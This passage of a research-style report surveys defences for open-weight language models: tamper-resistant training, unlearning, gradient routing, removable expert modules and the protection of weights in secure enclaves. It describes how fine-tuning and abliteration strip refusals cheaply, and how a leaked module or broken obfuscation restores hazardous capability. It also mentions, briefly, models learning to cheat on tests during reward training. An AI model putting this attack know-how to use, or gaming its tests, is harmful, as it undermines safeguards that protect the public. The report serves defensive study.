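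In the fourth test, the researchers reset the entries that the small model uses to represent particular names in its input. Recall of the related facts fell to 6 percent. Replacing the reset entries with ones from a sister model raised recall to between 77 and 82 percent, but the replacements carried some of the facts themselves, so it is unclear how much knowledge had remained in the rest of the model. This method is hard to apply to most modern models because they split names into pieces that are shared with other words.

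These experiments used small models and mostly older unlearning methods, many of them designed to protect privacy rather than to withstand an attacker. Other teams have trained models to resist fine-tuning.

### Training a model to resist

The best-known attempt is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the current model on harmful examples. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would be less harmful. In simplified form, the training tries to make this total small:

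average of H(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a + λ × damage to ordinary abilities,

where H measures how harmful the model is after an attack and λ sets how much the developer cares about ordinary abilities. Proud and Fram's standard takes the worst result over all attacks within a budget, while TAR takes the average over the attacks its developer thought to simulate.

This kind of resistance proved fragile. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Few Steps Further* that Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier defence and overturned the original conclusions with small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point or different training data.

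TAR also weakens the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine types of attack, counting only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. It rated harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were, and every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it scored only 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, but some came from answers in the wrong format.

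The same team built seven defences itself, on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. Against this attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. As with frozen layers, a defence that could prevent accidental damage did little against a determined attacker.

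Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps training. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each is built to resist a limited attack, such as a short simulated one or a small change to the weights. The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. The researchers tested six of the defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, continuing each attack for up to 3,375 steps on 9,000 harmful examples.

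All 72 attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest was only 0.022. The defences made practically no difference in the strongest attack on Llama-3.1-8B, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one reached 0.528.

One combination did resist the attacks, with the VAA defence keeping the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. The defended model also started out less capable, scoring 42.5 percent on general tests compared with 66.4 percent for the original. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the model's general score fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent during the strongest attack, so the attacker got a less capable model. Each attack ran only once, with the same set of examples, and nobody knows whether Zephyr would have resisted a longer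 attack.

Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of additional training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether obtaining suitable examples is a serious obstacle. It hardly seems to be one for refusal, since a hundred examples were enough in the freezing study and the model didn't have to learn anything new from them.

### Making neurons unresponsive

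A newer proposal tries to weaken the calculation that fine-tuning depends on. Slightly raising a weight of the neuron with a sum of −2 might bring the sum to −1.9, but the output would stay at 0. Because the output doesn't change, the training software leaves that weight as it is.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to put selected neurons into this state. They briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and note which neurons become more active. Then they train the original so that those neurons receive strongly negative sums whenever the subject comes up. The functions in current models flatten out gradually instead of stopping at zero, so this weakens the signal without eliminating it. In one model, the signal through the chosen neurons fell by about 24 percent.

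The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge after 125 steps of fine-tuning on the subject. Lower is better for the defender.

| Subject | No defence | Best older method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.4 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 43.8 | 31.1 | 30.2 |

Sealing did much better than no defence but less than one percentage point better than older unlearning methods. The attack also lasted only 150 steps, and several of the defences in the previous comparison looked good early on and failed later.

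The team also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning private facts it had never seen. It helped on some smaller models. When the attack and the defence used different examples, the attacker could extract the facts from the largest model, which has 9 billion weights, about as easily as from an undefended model (92.9 compared with 90.9 out of 100). When both used the same examples, the score fell to 45.1, but a developer can't expect to know the attacker's data in advance.

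### When fine-tuning is no longer the cheapest route

Even if one of these defences eventually makes fine-tuning difficult, an attacker can still look for another way in. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that trains a model so that changes that improve its harmful answers make its ordinary answers worse. Instead of fine-tuning, they used abliteration to remove refusal.

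The table below shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered on one benchmark. The third column counts a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded, and the last column uses a single variant chosen in advance.

| Defence | No attack | Any of 96 variants | One variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85 | – |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 58 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 6 |

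SEAM is meant to make fine-tuning backfire, but abliteration doesn't use fine-tuning. TAR did much better here, though its advantage is less certain on another benchmark, where the paper gives both 33 and 77 percent for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks that the defences train against, which reduced abliteration's success by 10 to 20 percent.

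By the earlier formula, publishing a capability's location helps attackers more when fine-tuning is harder. Take a suppressed capability with S = 40 and E = 1, as in the first section's table. If fine-tuning takes 5 units of effort (R = 5), knowing the location saves the attacker 4. If a better defence raises R to 30, the saving grows to 29, and once R passes 41, it is 40. Each of these increases in R makes the attack harder for someone without the location, but an attacker who knows it still needs only 1 unit of effort.

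A developer who makes fine-tuning harder but leaves the capability in the file therefore takes a greater risk by publishing the capability's location. To avoid that risk, the defence would also have to raise E, so that someone who knows the location can't easily use it. At present, R is usually so low that the location of a suppressed capability is of little use to an attacker who can fine-tune.

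## Does a published place help once the capability has been deleted from it?

We assumed in the first section that knowing where a deleted capability used to be doesn't make it easier to teach again. Relearning could also be easy because deletion left much of the capability elsewhere in the model. Since 2024 several teams have measured how much remains, with encouraging results for small models trained from the start so that a capability could be deleted later. None of their tests let an attacker use the location.

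### What deletion has to match

Researchers judge deletion by comparing it with data filtering, because a model that was never trained on text about a subject has nothing to recover. A filtered model also has no emptied place for anyone to publish. If a model with a deleted part resists relearning as well as a filtered model does, its remaining weights probably hold little more about the subject than a filtered model's would.

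Filtering is hard to do well, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that catches 98 percent of hazardous biology text, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous, and it removes more than 8 percent of the training data. A more lenient filter would waste less data but miss more hazardous text, and training on any missed document can spread hazardous knowledge to every part of the model. A developer who wants several versions of a model, each missing a different subject, also needs a separate training run for each.

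### Choosing which weights learn

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the developer decide which weights may learn from which text. For a single weight, the idea comes down to

new weight = old weight − η × m × g,

where g is the correction that the training software calculates from an example (the gradient), η sets the size of each step, and m is a mask, usually 1 to let the weight learn or 0 to stop it. Suppose a sentence about viruses produces a g of 0.4 for a general weight and 0.3 for a reserved one, and η is 0.1. Without masks, the two weights would fall by 0.04 and 0.03. With masks of 0 and 1, the general weight stays where it is and only the reserved one changes. After many such sentences, the reserved weights should hold most of what the model has learned about viruses,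 and the developer can delete them.

The team first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws the pictures from those numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first half of the numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the second half. A separate program given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

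In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one of the many numbers that pass between the model's layers. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words.

### Why unlabelled text drifts to the same weights

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled text first builds up useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then help the model predict related unlabelled text, because the model uses all its weights to make predictions. The model makes fewer errors on that text, so training changes the general weights less and they don't learn the subject separately.

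Suppose the general weights alone would give the right next word a probability of 0.1, and adding the reserved weights raises it to 0.8. The training correction to that word's score is proportional to the gap between its probability and 1, which shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2. Training therefore changes the general weights much less than it would without the reserved ones.

If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the two groups of weights can't work together. It did fail in DEMix, an older design in which each text passes through either the general part or the specialised part of a layer, never both. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject went through the general part, which learned the subject.

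The first relearning tests were small. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They then retrained it on 64 of those stories. Data filtering resisted the retraining best when every such story was labelled. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, once the researchers allowed for the general damage that routing had caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, though the model also became worse at other stories.

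They also routed 20 words related to virology in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the reserved part damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little training on ordinary text. They then retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss on such text ended 0.182 above where it had started. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, so the model gave correct tokens about 17 percent less probability on average (e^−0.182 ≈ 0.83). On ordinary text the reduction was about 3 percent. The model had lost something specific to biology, but not very much, given that the attacker had only two examples.

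### Stricter rules and a harder test

*Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a stricter version, selective gradient masking. The 2024 method blocks corrections as they travel back through the network, which also disturbs the weights they would have reached later. The newer method calculates all the corrections normally and then discards the ones it doesn't want. Its rules depend on how confident the developer is about each text:

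| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as general | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle rule prepares the model for the deletion, since it has to predict general text without any help from the reserved weights.

The team measured how much of an unwanted capability remains after deletion, using a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage, the ratio of those 965,000 tokens to the 144 million unlabelled ones, was therefore about 0.7 percent. Under data filtering it would be 100 percent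 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which is promising for larger ones, but the team tested only models with 8 million to 64 million weights.

The researchers examined the corrections and found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. But the general weights received corrections of similar size from Spanish and English, with those from English only slightly larger. The paper suggests that the direction of a correction matters as well as its size. The leakage figures support the explanation for absorption, but it is incomplete until someone checks this suggestion.

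For a more realistic test, the team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, then removed its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they had reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (which relate words to one another) for biology. They compared this model with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned every weight in each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles.

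| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to regain it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology only) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (related subjects too) | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million tokens. The attacker needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training text contained. Computing was much easier to obtain, since the 350 extra steps added less than 4 percent to the original 9,689. An attacker who already has a large collection of text on the subject would have fairly little difficulty, and the same is true for a filtered model.

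Some of the resistance may have come from general damage. The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones at ordinary text, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check, the team stopped the filtered models' training early, when they were as weak as the masked model, and repeated the attack. In this comparison, the masked model resisted the attack for about as long as the weakly filtered one. It regained biology faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

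### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues use a similar method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to build the model with four removable modules described in the first section. They report their results as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = s(loss of the model being tested) / s(final loss of the baseline),

where the baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything, and s is the training step at which it reached a given loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.0 on virology text. It passed 2.1 at step 6,000. A model whose virology module has been deleted and whose loss is 2.1 gets a ratio of 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6.

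The model's loss is only 5 percent higher, so the ratio doesn't mean that it has lost 40 percent of its virology. The ratio drops so far because loss falls slowly late in training. In practice the ratio can't reach zero, because grammar and general science help any model predict a virology paper.

GRAM's masking is looser than the rules in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The general weights and the virology module together predict virology text, and the module always learns from it. In the main experiments, the general weights also learned from it half the time. On general text, a randomly chosen module was active about a fifth of the time, so that the general weights learned to work with and without a module.

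Allowing the general weights to learn from specialist text makes the model better but deletion less effective. In a small model trained on children's stories, when the general weights never learned from the specialist topics, the ratio on those topics was 0.69 after deletion and 0.78 after retraining. When they always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97, so retraining brought back nearly everything, but the ratio on general stories also rose from 0.90 to 0.97. A developer can therefore publish a diagram of a module while much of the knowledge of its subject is in the general weights, and only a relearning test would reveal this.

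In one test, the same story model had to continue a tale about a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a whirring noise. With the module for alien encounters switched on, Samuel found a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, the story still made sense but had no aliens, and Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

In the relearning test described in the first section, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on the 512 passages, going over them up to 200 times, and used the attacker's best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, but the fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method. In the story model, which faced a smaller attack, the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 with MaxEnt.

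This resistance grew with size in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the attacker always had the same 512 passages, which amounted to about 22 percent of the smallest model's original material on each subject and about 0.2 percent of the largest model's. Some of the improvement probably comes from the attack becoming relatively smaller. Roland and colleagues also caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms, but the baseline they are measured against has improved even more.

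### When half the labels are missing

Absorption should matter most when developers can't label everything. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering treats unlabelled text as general, so half of the virology text stayed in the filtered model's training data. GRAM used and updated every weight on unlabelled text and relied on absorption to separate the subjects. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

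A simpler method trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a small detachable add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each sensitive subject. When the labels are complete, this works about as well as GRAM, and deleting an add-on leaves weights that were never trained on that subject. With half the labels missing, the supposedly general text contained plenty of virology, and the method did as badly as filtering, again with a ratio of 0.85.

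The advantage may be smaller in practice. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as a hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document. They list such errors as an open question. The experiment also measured only what the models knew right after deletion, so it doesn't show how quickly an attacker would restore the rest.

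Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extend the idea from knowledge to behavior. They use it to collect and delete unwanted behaviors, such as cheating on tests, that models learn when developers train them with rewards.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods for removing knowledge have to be in place from the start of training, so they don't help with models that developers already have. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried instead to move hazardous knowledge within finished models. Their method, REX (relocating into removable experts), works on models that divide their layers into experts.

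REX adds eight new experts to each layer. They begin as copies of the existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and the developer weakens the originals. In the training that follows, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and is processed without the new ones. The router is trained on both kinds of text, with two penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

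Jin and colleagues tested this on three open models with a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. The further training in the last four rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Percentage correct on hazardous biology | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
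| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, tuned as a rival method | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| Further training of the RMU model | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| Further training of the original after the same light clean-up | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Further training after deletion and clean-up | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Further training with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

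After extra training, REX rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent on Qwen3.5, while RMU, which had been the best of nine older methods before that training, rose from 44.1 to 78.3. But the team gave the REX model this training with its hazardous experts still attached, and deleted them afterwards. Much of the knowledge that came back had collected in those experts, so deleting them removed it. A developer can follow this order before a release, but somebody who downloads the finished model can't, because the experts are no longer in the file.

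The model reached 63.0 percent when the same training came after the deletion, a result that better represents an outsider. REX still did better than clean-up alone, by about 16 points on each of the three models. But on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score returned almost exactly to its level before the clean-up, as if the training had undone the clean-up and left only the effect of deletion. Gemma 4 kept more of the clean-up's effect.

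Deletion alone removed only 35 percent of Qwen3.5's score above guessing and 16 percent of Gemma 4's. Deleting the same number of ordinary experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score, so the new experts did hold something that ordinary ones did not. But most of the measured knowledge remained in the original weights, including parts that the relocation never touched. Gathering all of a subject in one place is much harder in a finished model than during the original training.

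The scores rose without the model studying any biology, because Jin and colleagues had taken the life-science material out of the training data. A real attacker would presumably train the model on biology, and these experiments didn't measure how far the scores would rise then.

### Subjects that do not separate cleanly

Developers want to delete the dangerous part of a subject and keep the useful part, but the two often share the same facts. After deletion and clean-up, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent on an exam covering ten ordinary biology and health subjects, while a version that had only the clean-up scored 85.8 percent. On all other subjects, they scored within a point of each other (83.2 and 84.2 percent). Jin and colleagues see this as evidence that deletion removes knowledge more thoroughly. The lower biology and health score also makes the public model less useful to people such as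 students and nurses.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, removing biology also weakened performance in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. By a measure similar to the compute ratio, the masked model lost 38 percent of the value of its training in those subjects, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict one. The loss on general subjects was about 5 percent. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate wanted and unwanted capabilities that overlap a great deal.

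Their tests can't show how much dangerous ability is left, because they measure how well a model predicts text. A model might predict virology papers badly and still give one piece of useful advice, or predict them well and be useless in a laboratory. The exam used by Jin and colleagues is closer to a real task, but answering multiple-choice questions is still very different from carrying out a project. Deletion also leaves a model able to use information it is given, so *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that its models, like filtered ones, will be vulnerable to an attacker who supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

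### Did the attackers know which weights were empty?

The researchers knew which weights they had emptied, but no experiment described in this section tested an attacker who used that knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* fine-tuned the whole model. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same passages, whether or not the model had ever had a module. Cloud and colleagues retrained on a handful of examples in their main tests, and Jin and colleagues gave every model the same ordinary training.

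They therefore measured R, the effort for someone who doesn't use the location, but not E, the effort for someone who does. Publishing the place a capability was deleted from can save an attacker at most the difference between R and E, and nobody has published a figure for that difference.

The relearning results ease the worry, raised earlier by the locked circuits, that whatever surrounds a deleted function might reveal it or at least make it easier to restore. If the weights around the place where a capability was deleted made relearning much easier, the masked model and GRAM should have recovered faster than filtered models, and overall they didn't. This evidence covers attackers who retrain all the weights, on models with at most a few billion of them.

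Secrecy may be impossible anyway. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero, and anyone who opens the file can see a block of zeros in every layer. S is then close to zero, so a published diagram adds nothing to what the file already shows. Jin and colleagues remove their experts completely, which leaves no visible gap, so an outsider could learn something new from documentation.

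A diagram of the deleted experts would not show where the remaining hazardous knowledge is. In the REX models, most of the knowledge that survived deletion was spread through experts and other weights that the relocation had failed to clear. An attacker could bring some of it back through ordinary training without looking for it. Developers of models like these gain more from reducing what is left behind than from hiding where the deleted experts were.

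## What if the removable part is kept for trusted users?

Deleting a capability also takes it away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers or the staff who defend a hospital's computers. A developer may therefore want to keep the removable part and switch it on only for them. In the first section's invented example, publishing the location helped an attacker most in this case, because the capability was still in the file and teaching it to the model again would have taken a lot of work. Whether this happens in practice depends on which weights the attacker has.

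### Designs that keep the knowledge

Each of the four removable modules in GRAM makes up about 5 percent of the complete model, and Roland and colleagues showed that its switch can also work as a dial. In each layer,

output = core(x) + t × module(x),

where x is what the layer receives and t sets how much the module contributes. If the core produces 2 and the module 3, the output is 2 when t is 0, 3.5 when t is 0.5, and 5 when t is 1. As the researchers raised t from 0 to 1 for the virology module, the model's compute ratio on virology climbed steadily to about 0.98, close to that of an ordinary model trained on everything. Its performance on general text didn't change. Restoring the capability took no training at all.

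The modules also work together. The model did about as well on virology with all four switched on as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four active. Detachable add-ons called LoRA adapters got worse when the team combined them. It is unknown whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and Anthropic is not sure it will ever use the method in its own products.

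REX moves hazardous knowledge into new experts in an already trained model, and much of that separation lasted through later training. Jin and colleagues propose that the developer keep the removed experts, serve the full model to authorised users and release the model without them to the public.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) takes the idea much further, with a separate switch for each of about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer of the model has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator uses an article's title to pick 100 neurons from the pool, and only those and the shared ones are active while the model trains on that article. Facts that appear in many articles tend to settle in the shared neurons, and facts from a single article tend to settle in the 100 picked for it. To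 withhold an article, the developer leaves its 100 neurons off, without changing the model's weights.

In another test, the team treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts when the books' neurons were on and about a city council when they were off. With the neurons off, it relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps. But this result applies only to an attacker who doesn't turn the neurons back on. Anyone who has all the weights and the program that picks the neurons can do so, because the program needs only the source's name.

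The developer could instead permanently delete a source's neurons by setting them to zero. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments tested only switching. Each article uses 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000, so any two articles have on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons in common. Deleting one article would therefore remove about 1.25 percent of another's neurons, and after 80 deletions the remaining articles would have about 37 percent of theirs left. A developer who wanted to delete all of virology would do better to treat it as a single source from the start, as the team did with the books. The models had only 1 billion weights, and nobody has tried the method on a dangerous capability.

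### What the attacker holds

Someone who downloads a model with its module deleted is in the position the previous section described, and gains little from a diagram of where the module was.

A customer of a hosted service can't reach the module either, even if it is running on the same server. Clever wording sometimes gets a model to drop a refusal, but it can't add weights that the server has left out of the calculation. Knowing that the virology module sits beside the core in every layer doesn't help. The customer would need a trusted user's account or a bug in the software that decides who gets which module. A trusted user could also pass on the model's answers. RAND lists distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers, among the ways to copy a model without taking its file.

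A thief who takes the complete weights has the module and can turn it on. Publishing the module's position saves the thief almost no work, because a model with four modules has only 16 on/off combinations to try.

A thief who stole an ordinary model would also get the capability, because a model trained on everything and taught to refuse contains the same virology, and the refusals can be removed for little money. A labelled module therefore adds very little to the damage from a complete theft, compared with what developers do now. RAND puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and considers misuse easy once somebody has the weights.

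Modules could even make theft less damaging. Suppose a company runs its model on 1,000 servers, and only the 10 that serve vetted laboratories have the virology module. A thief who breaks into any of the other 990 gets the model without that module, whereas with an ordinary model the thief could get the virology capability from any of the 1,000. This would be less convenient for the company, since part of GRAM's appeal is that one copy of the model can serve every kind of user. But if every server keeps all the modules in memory and software picks among them, a thief can get the virology module by breaking into any server.

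That leaves two situations in which labelling adds real risk. One is a full model running on a machine that the attacker controls, such as a customer's own computer, with a software switch as the only barrier. This amounts to hiding a feature in a published program, and the history of white-box cryptography suggests that the protection would not last long. The other is a leak of the removable part by itself.

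### When the part leaks alone

Jin and colleagues' experiments show roughly how much an attacker would gain from a leaked part. In their final comparison, the public and full models differ only in whether the removed experts are attached. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice exams about hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25 percent. The last column gives scores for the original model after the same further training.

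| Model and subject | Public model | With the experts attached | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 42.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 55.0 | 78.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 41.3 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.3 | 50.3 | 55.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 29.8 | 55.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 34.0 | 45.1 | 51.1 |

With the experts attached, every model scored within 6 points of the original. Before the further training, attaching them to Qwen3.5 had alone raised its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent. Each layer of that model has 8 new experts and 256 existing ones, so the new ones make up about 3 percent of the total.

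Someone who stole the removable part from a company that had never released its model would have nothing to attach it to. Once the company publishes the reduced version, everyone has the other 95 or 97 percent and needs only the missing part to restore the full model. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For a modular model, the developer can therefore stop guarding most of the weights and concentrate on the removable part.

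But the removable part's small size helps a thief. Frontier models take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because copying that much data is easier to notice or prevent. Suppose a company limits what can leave its storage to one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 11.6 days to copy a one-terabyte model, but only about 14 hours to copy a part that makes up 5 percent of it. The company can set a lower limit for that part, but only if it has thought to protect it separately.

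The thief would also have to know which 5 percent to take, and a published diagram could help with that. But the information would be hard to keep secret anyway. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study of how to protect technical know-how, points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can get out in a brief conversation. The engineers who train, serve and test a modular model all have to know where the modules are. A company would do better to protect the modules themselves than to rely on none of those engineers ever mentioning their location.

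### Storing the part

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security and grouped its advice into five levels, based on which attackers a company wants to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists a few of the many measures each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Control over who can open sensitive files, encryption as far as practical |
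| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

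In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and SecurityWeek reported from the study that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. The first version of a detailed standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in May 2026. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked irreversibly.

The experts disagreed about some of the measures that would matter most for a module. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Some also considered limits on the flow of data extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

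A separate module might ease these disputes. Much of the difficulty arises because a popular model has to be online all the time for a great many users. A virology module serving a few dozen laboratories would not have to be, so a company could keep it at a higher security level than the rest of the model, with fewer copies and fewer people with access to it. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested any way of guarding the module, so this argument rests only on the design.

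Encryption protects the module only in storage. The processor needs the decrypted weights to run it, and anyone who controls the machine may be able to read them.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to read. The weights enter encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside the enclave. Using such hardware to protect data during computation is called confidential computing, and it is one of RAND's SL4 measures. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Anthropic has since set out design principles for an AI service that would use it to protect customers' data, the model's weights, or both.

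Running a whole model inside an enclave can be slow. Language models run on graphics chips, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that enclaves on those chips are mature mainly on NVIDIA's recent server chips. Phones and most other customer devices have enclaves only in their ordinary processors, where a whole model can take up to 50 times as long to run. Many researchers have therefore tried to protect a model by putting only part of it in the enclave and leaving the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics chip.

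Keeping only part of a model in an enclave has done little to protect it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five kinds of partial protection against an attacker who tries to build a working copy of the model. The attacker's copy was 4.24 times as accurate with no enclave as with the entire model in the enclave. With partial protection, it was still 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate.

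Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which developers worked. The developers trained the whole model on private data and only then chose which weights to protect, when the private knowledge had probably already spread through all the weights. It made little difference whether the enclave held the early layers, the late layers or the largest weights.

Other schemes leave the weights outside the enclave but disguise them, and the enclave corrects the results. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found a weakness common to five widely used disguises and proposed a stronger disguise. A year later Liu and colleagues broke that disguise, recovering classification models that gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs. A heavier version of the disguise cut the agreement for one model from about 96 to 48 percent but required more computation inside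 the enclave.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several leading schemes from 2025 share a vulnerability. They offer a stronger disguise but have tested it only against their existing attack, and they explicitly don't claim it is secure in general. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports recovering the protected contents of one layer of a model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe earlier disguises as either secure but slow or fast but insecure.

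These failures don't count against an enclave that holds the entire model, which a company with suitable server chips can aim for. They also don't rule out protecting a module, which avoids the mistake that Zhang and colleagues identified. Zhang's team fixed that mistake by separating the private part before training. They added small pieces to a public model, trained those pieces on the private data and put all of them in the enclave. This gave the same protection as enclosing the whole model, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes and no loss of accuracy.

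GRAM's modules resemble those pieces, but nobody has published a test of one in an enclave. Zhang and colleagues worked with networks that return only a label, while a language model returns pages of text. A GRAM module also has a section in every layer, so the enclave would have to exchange data with the graphics chip many times for each token. Such exchanges make the secure schemes slow, and a test would have to establish what information they leak.

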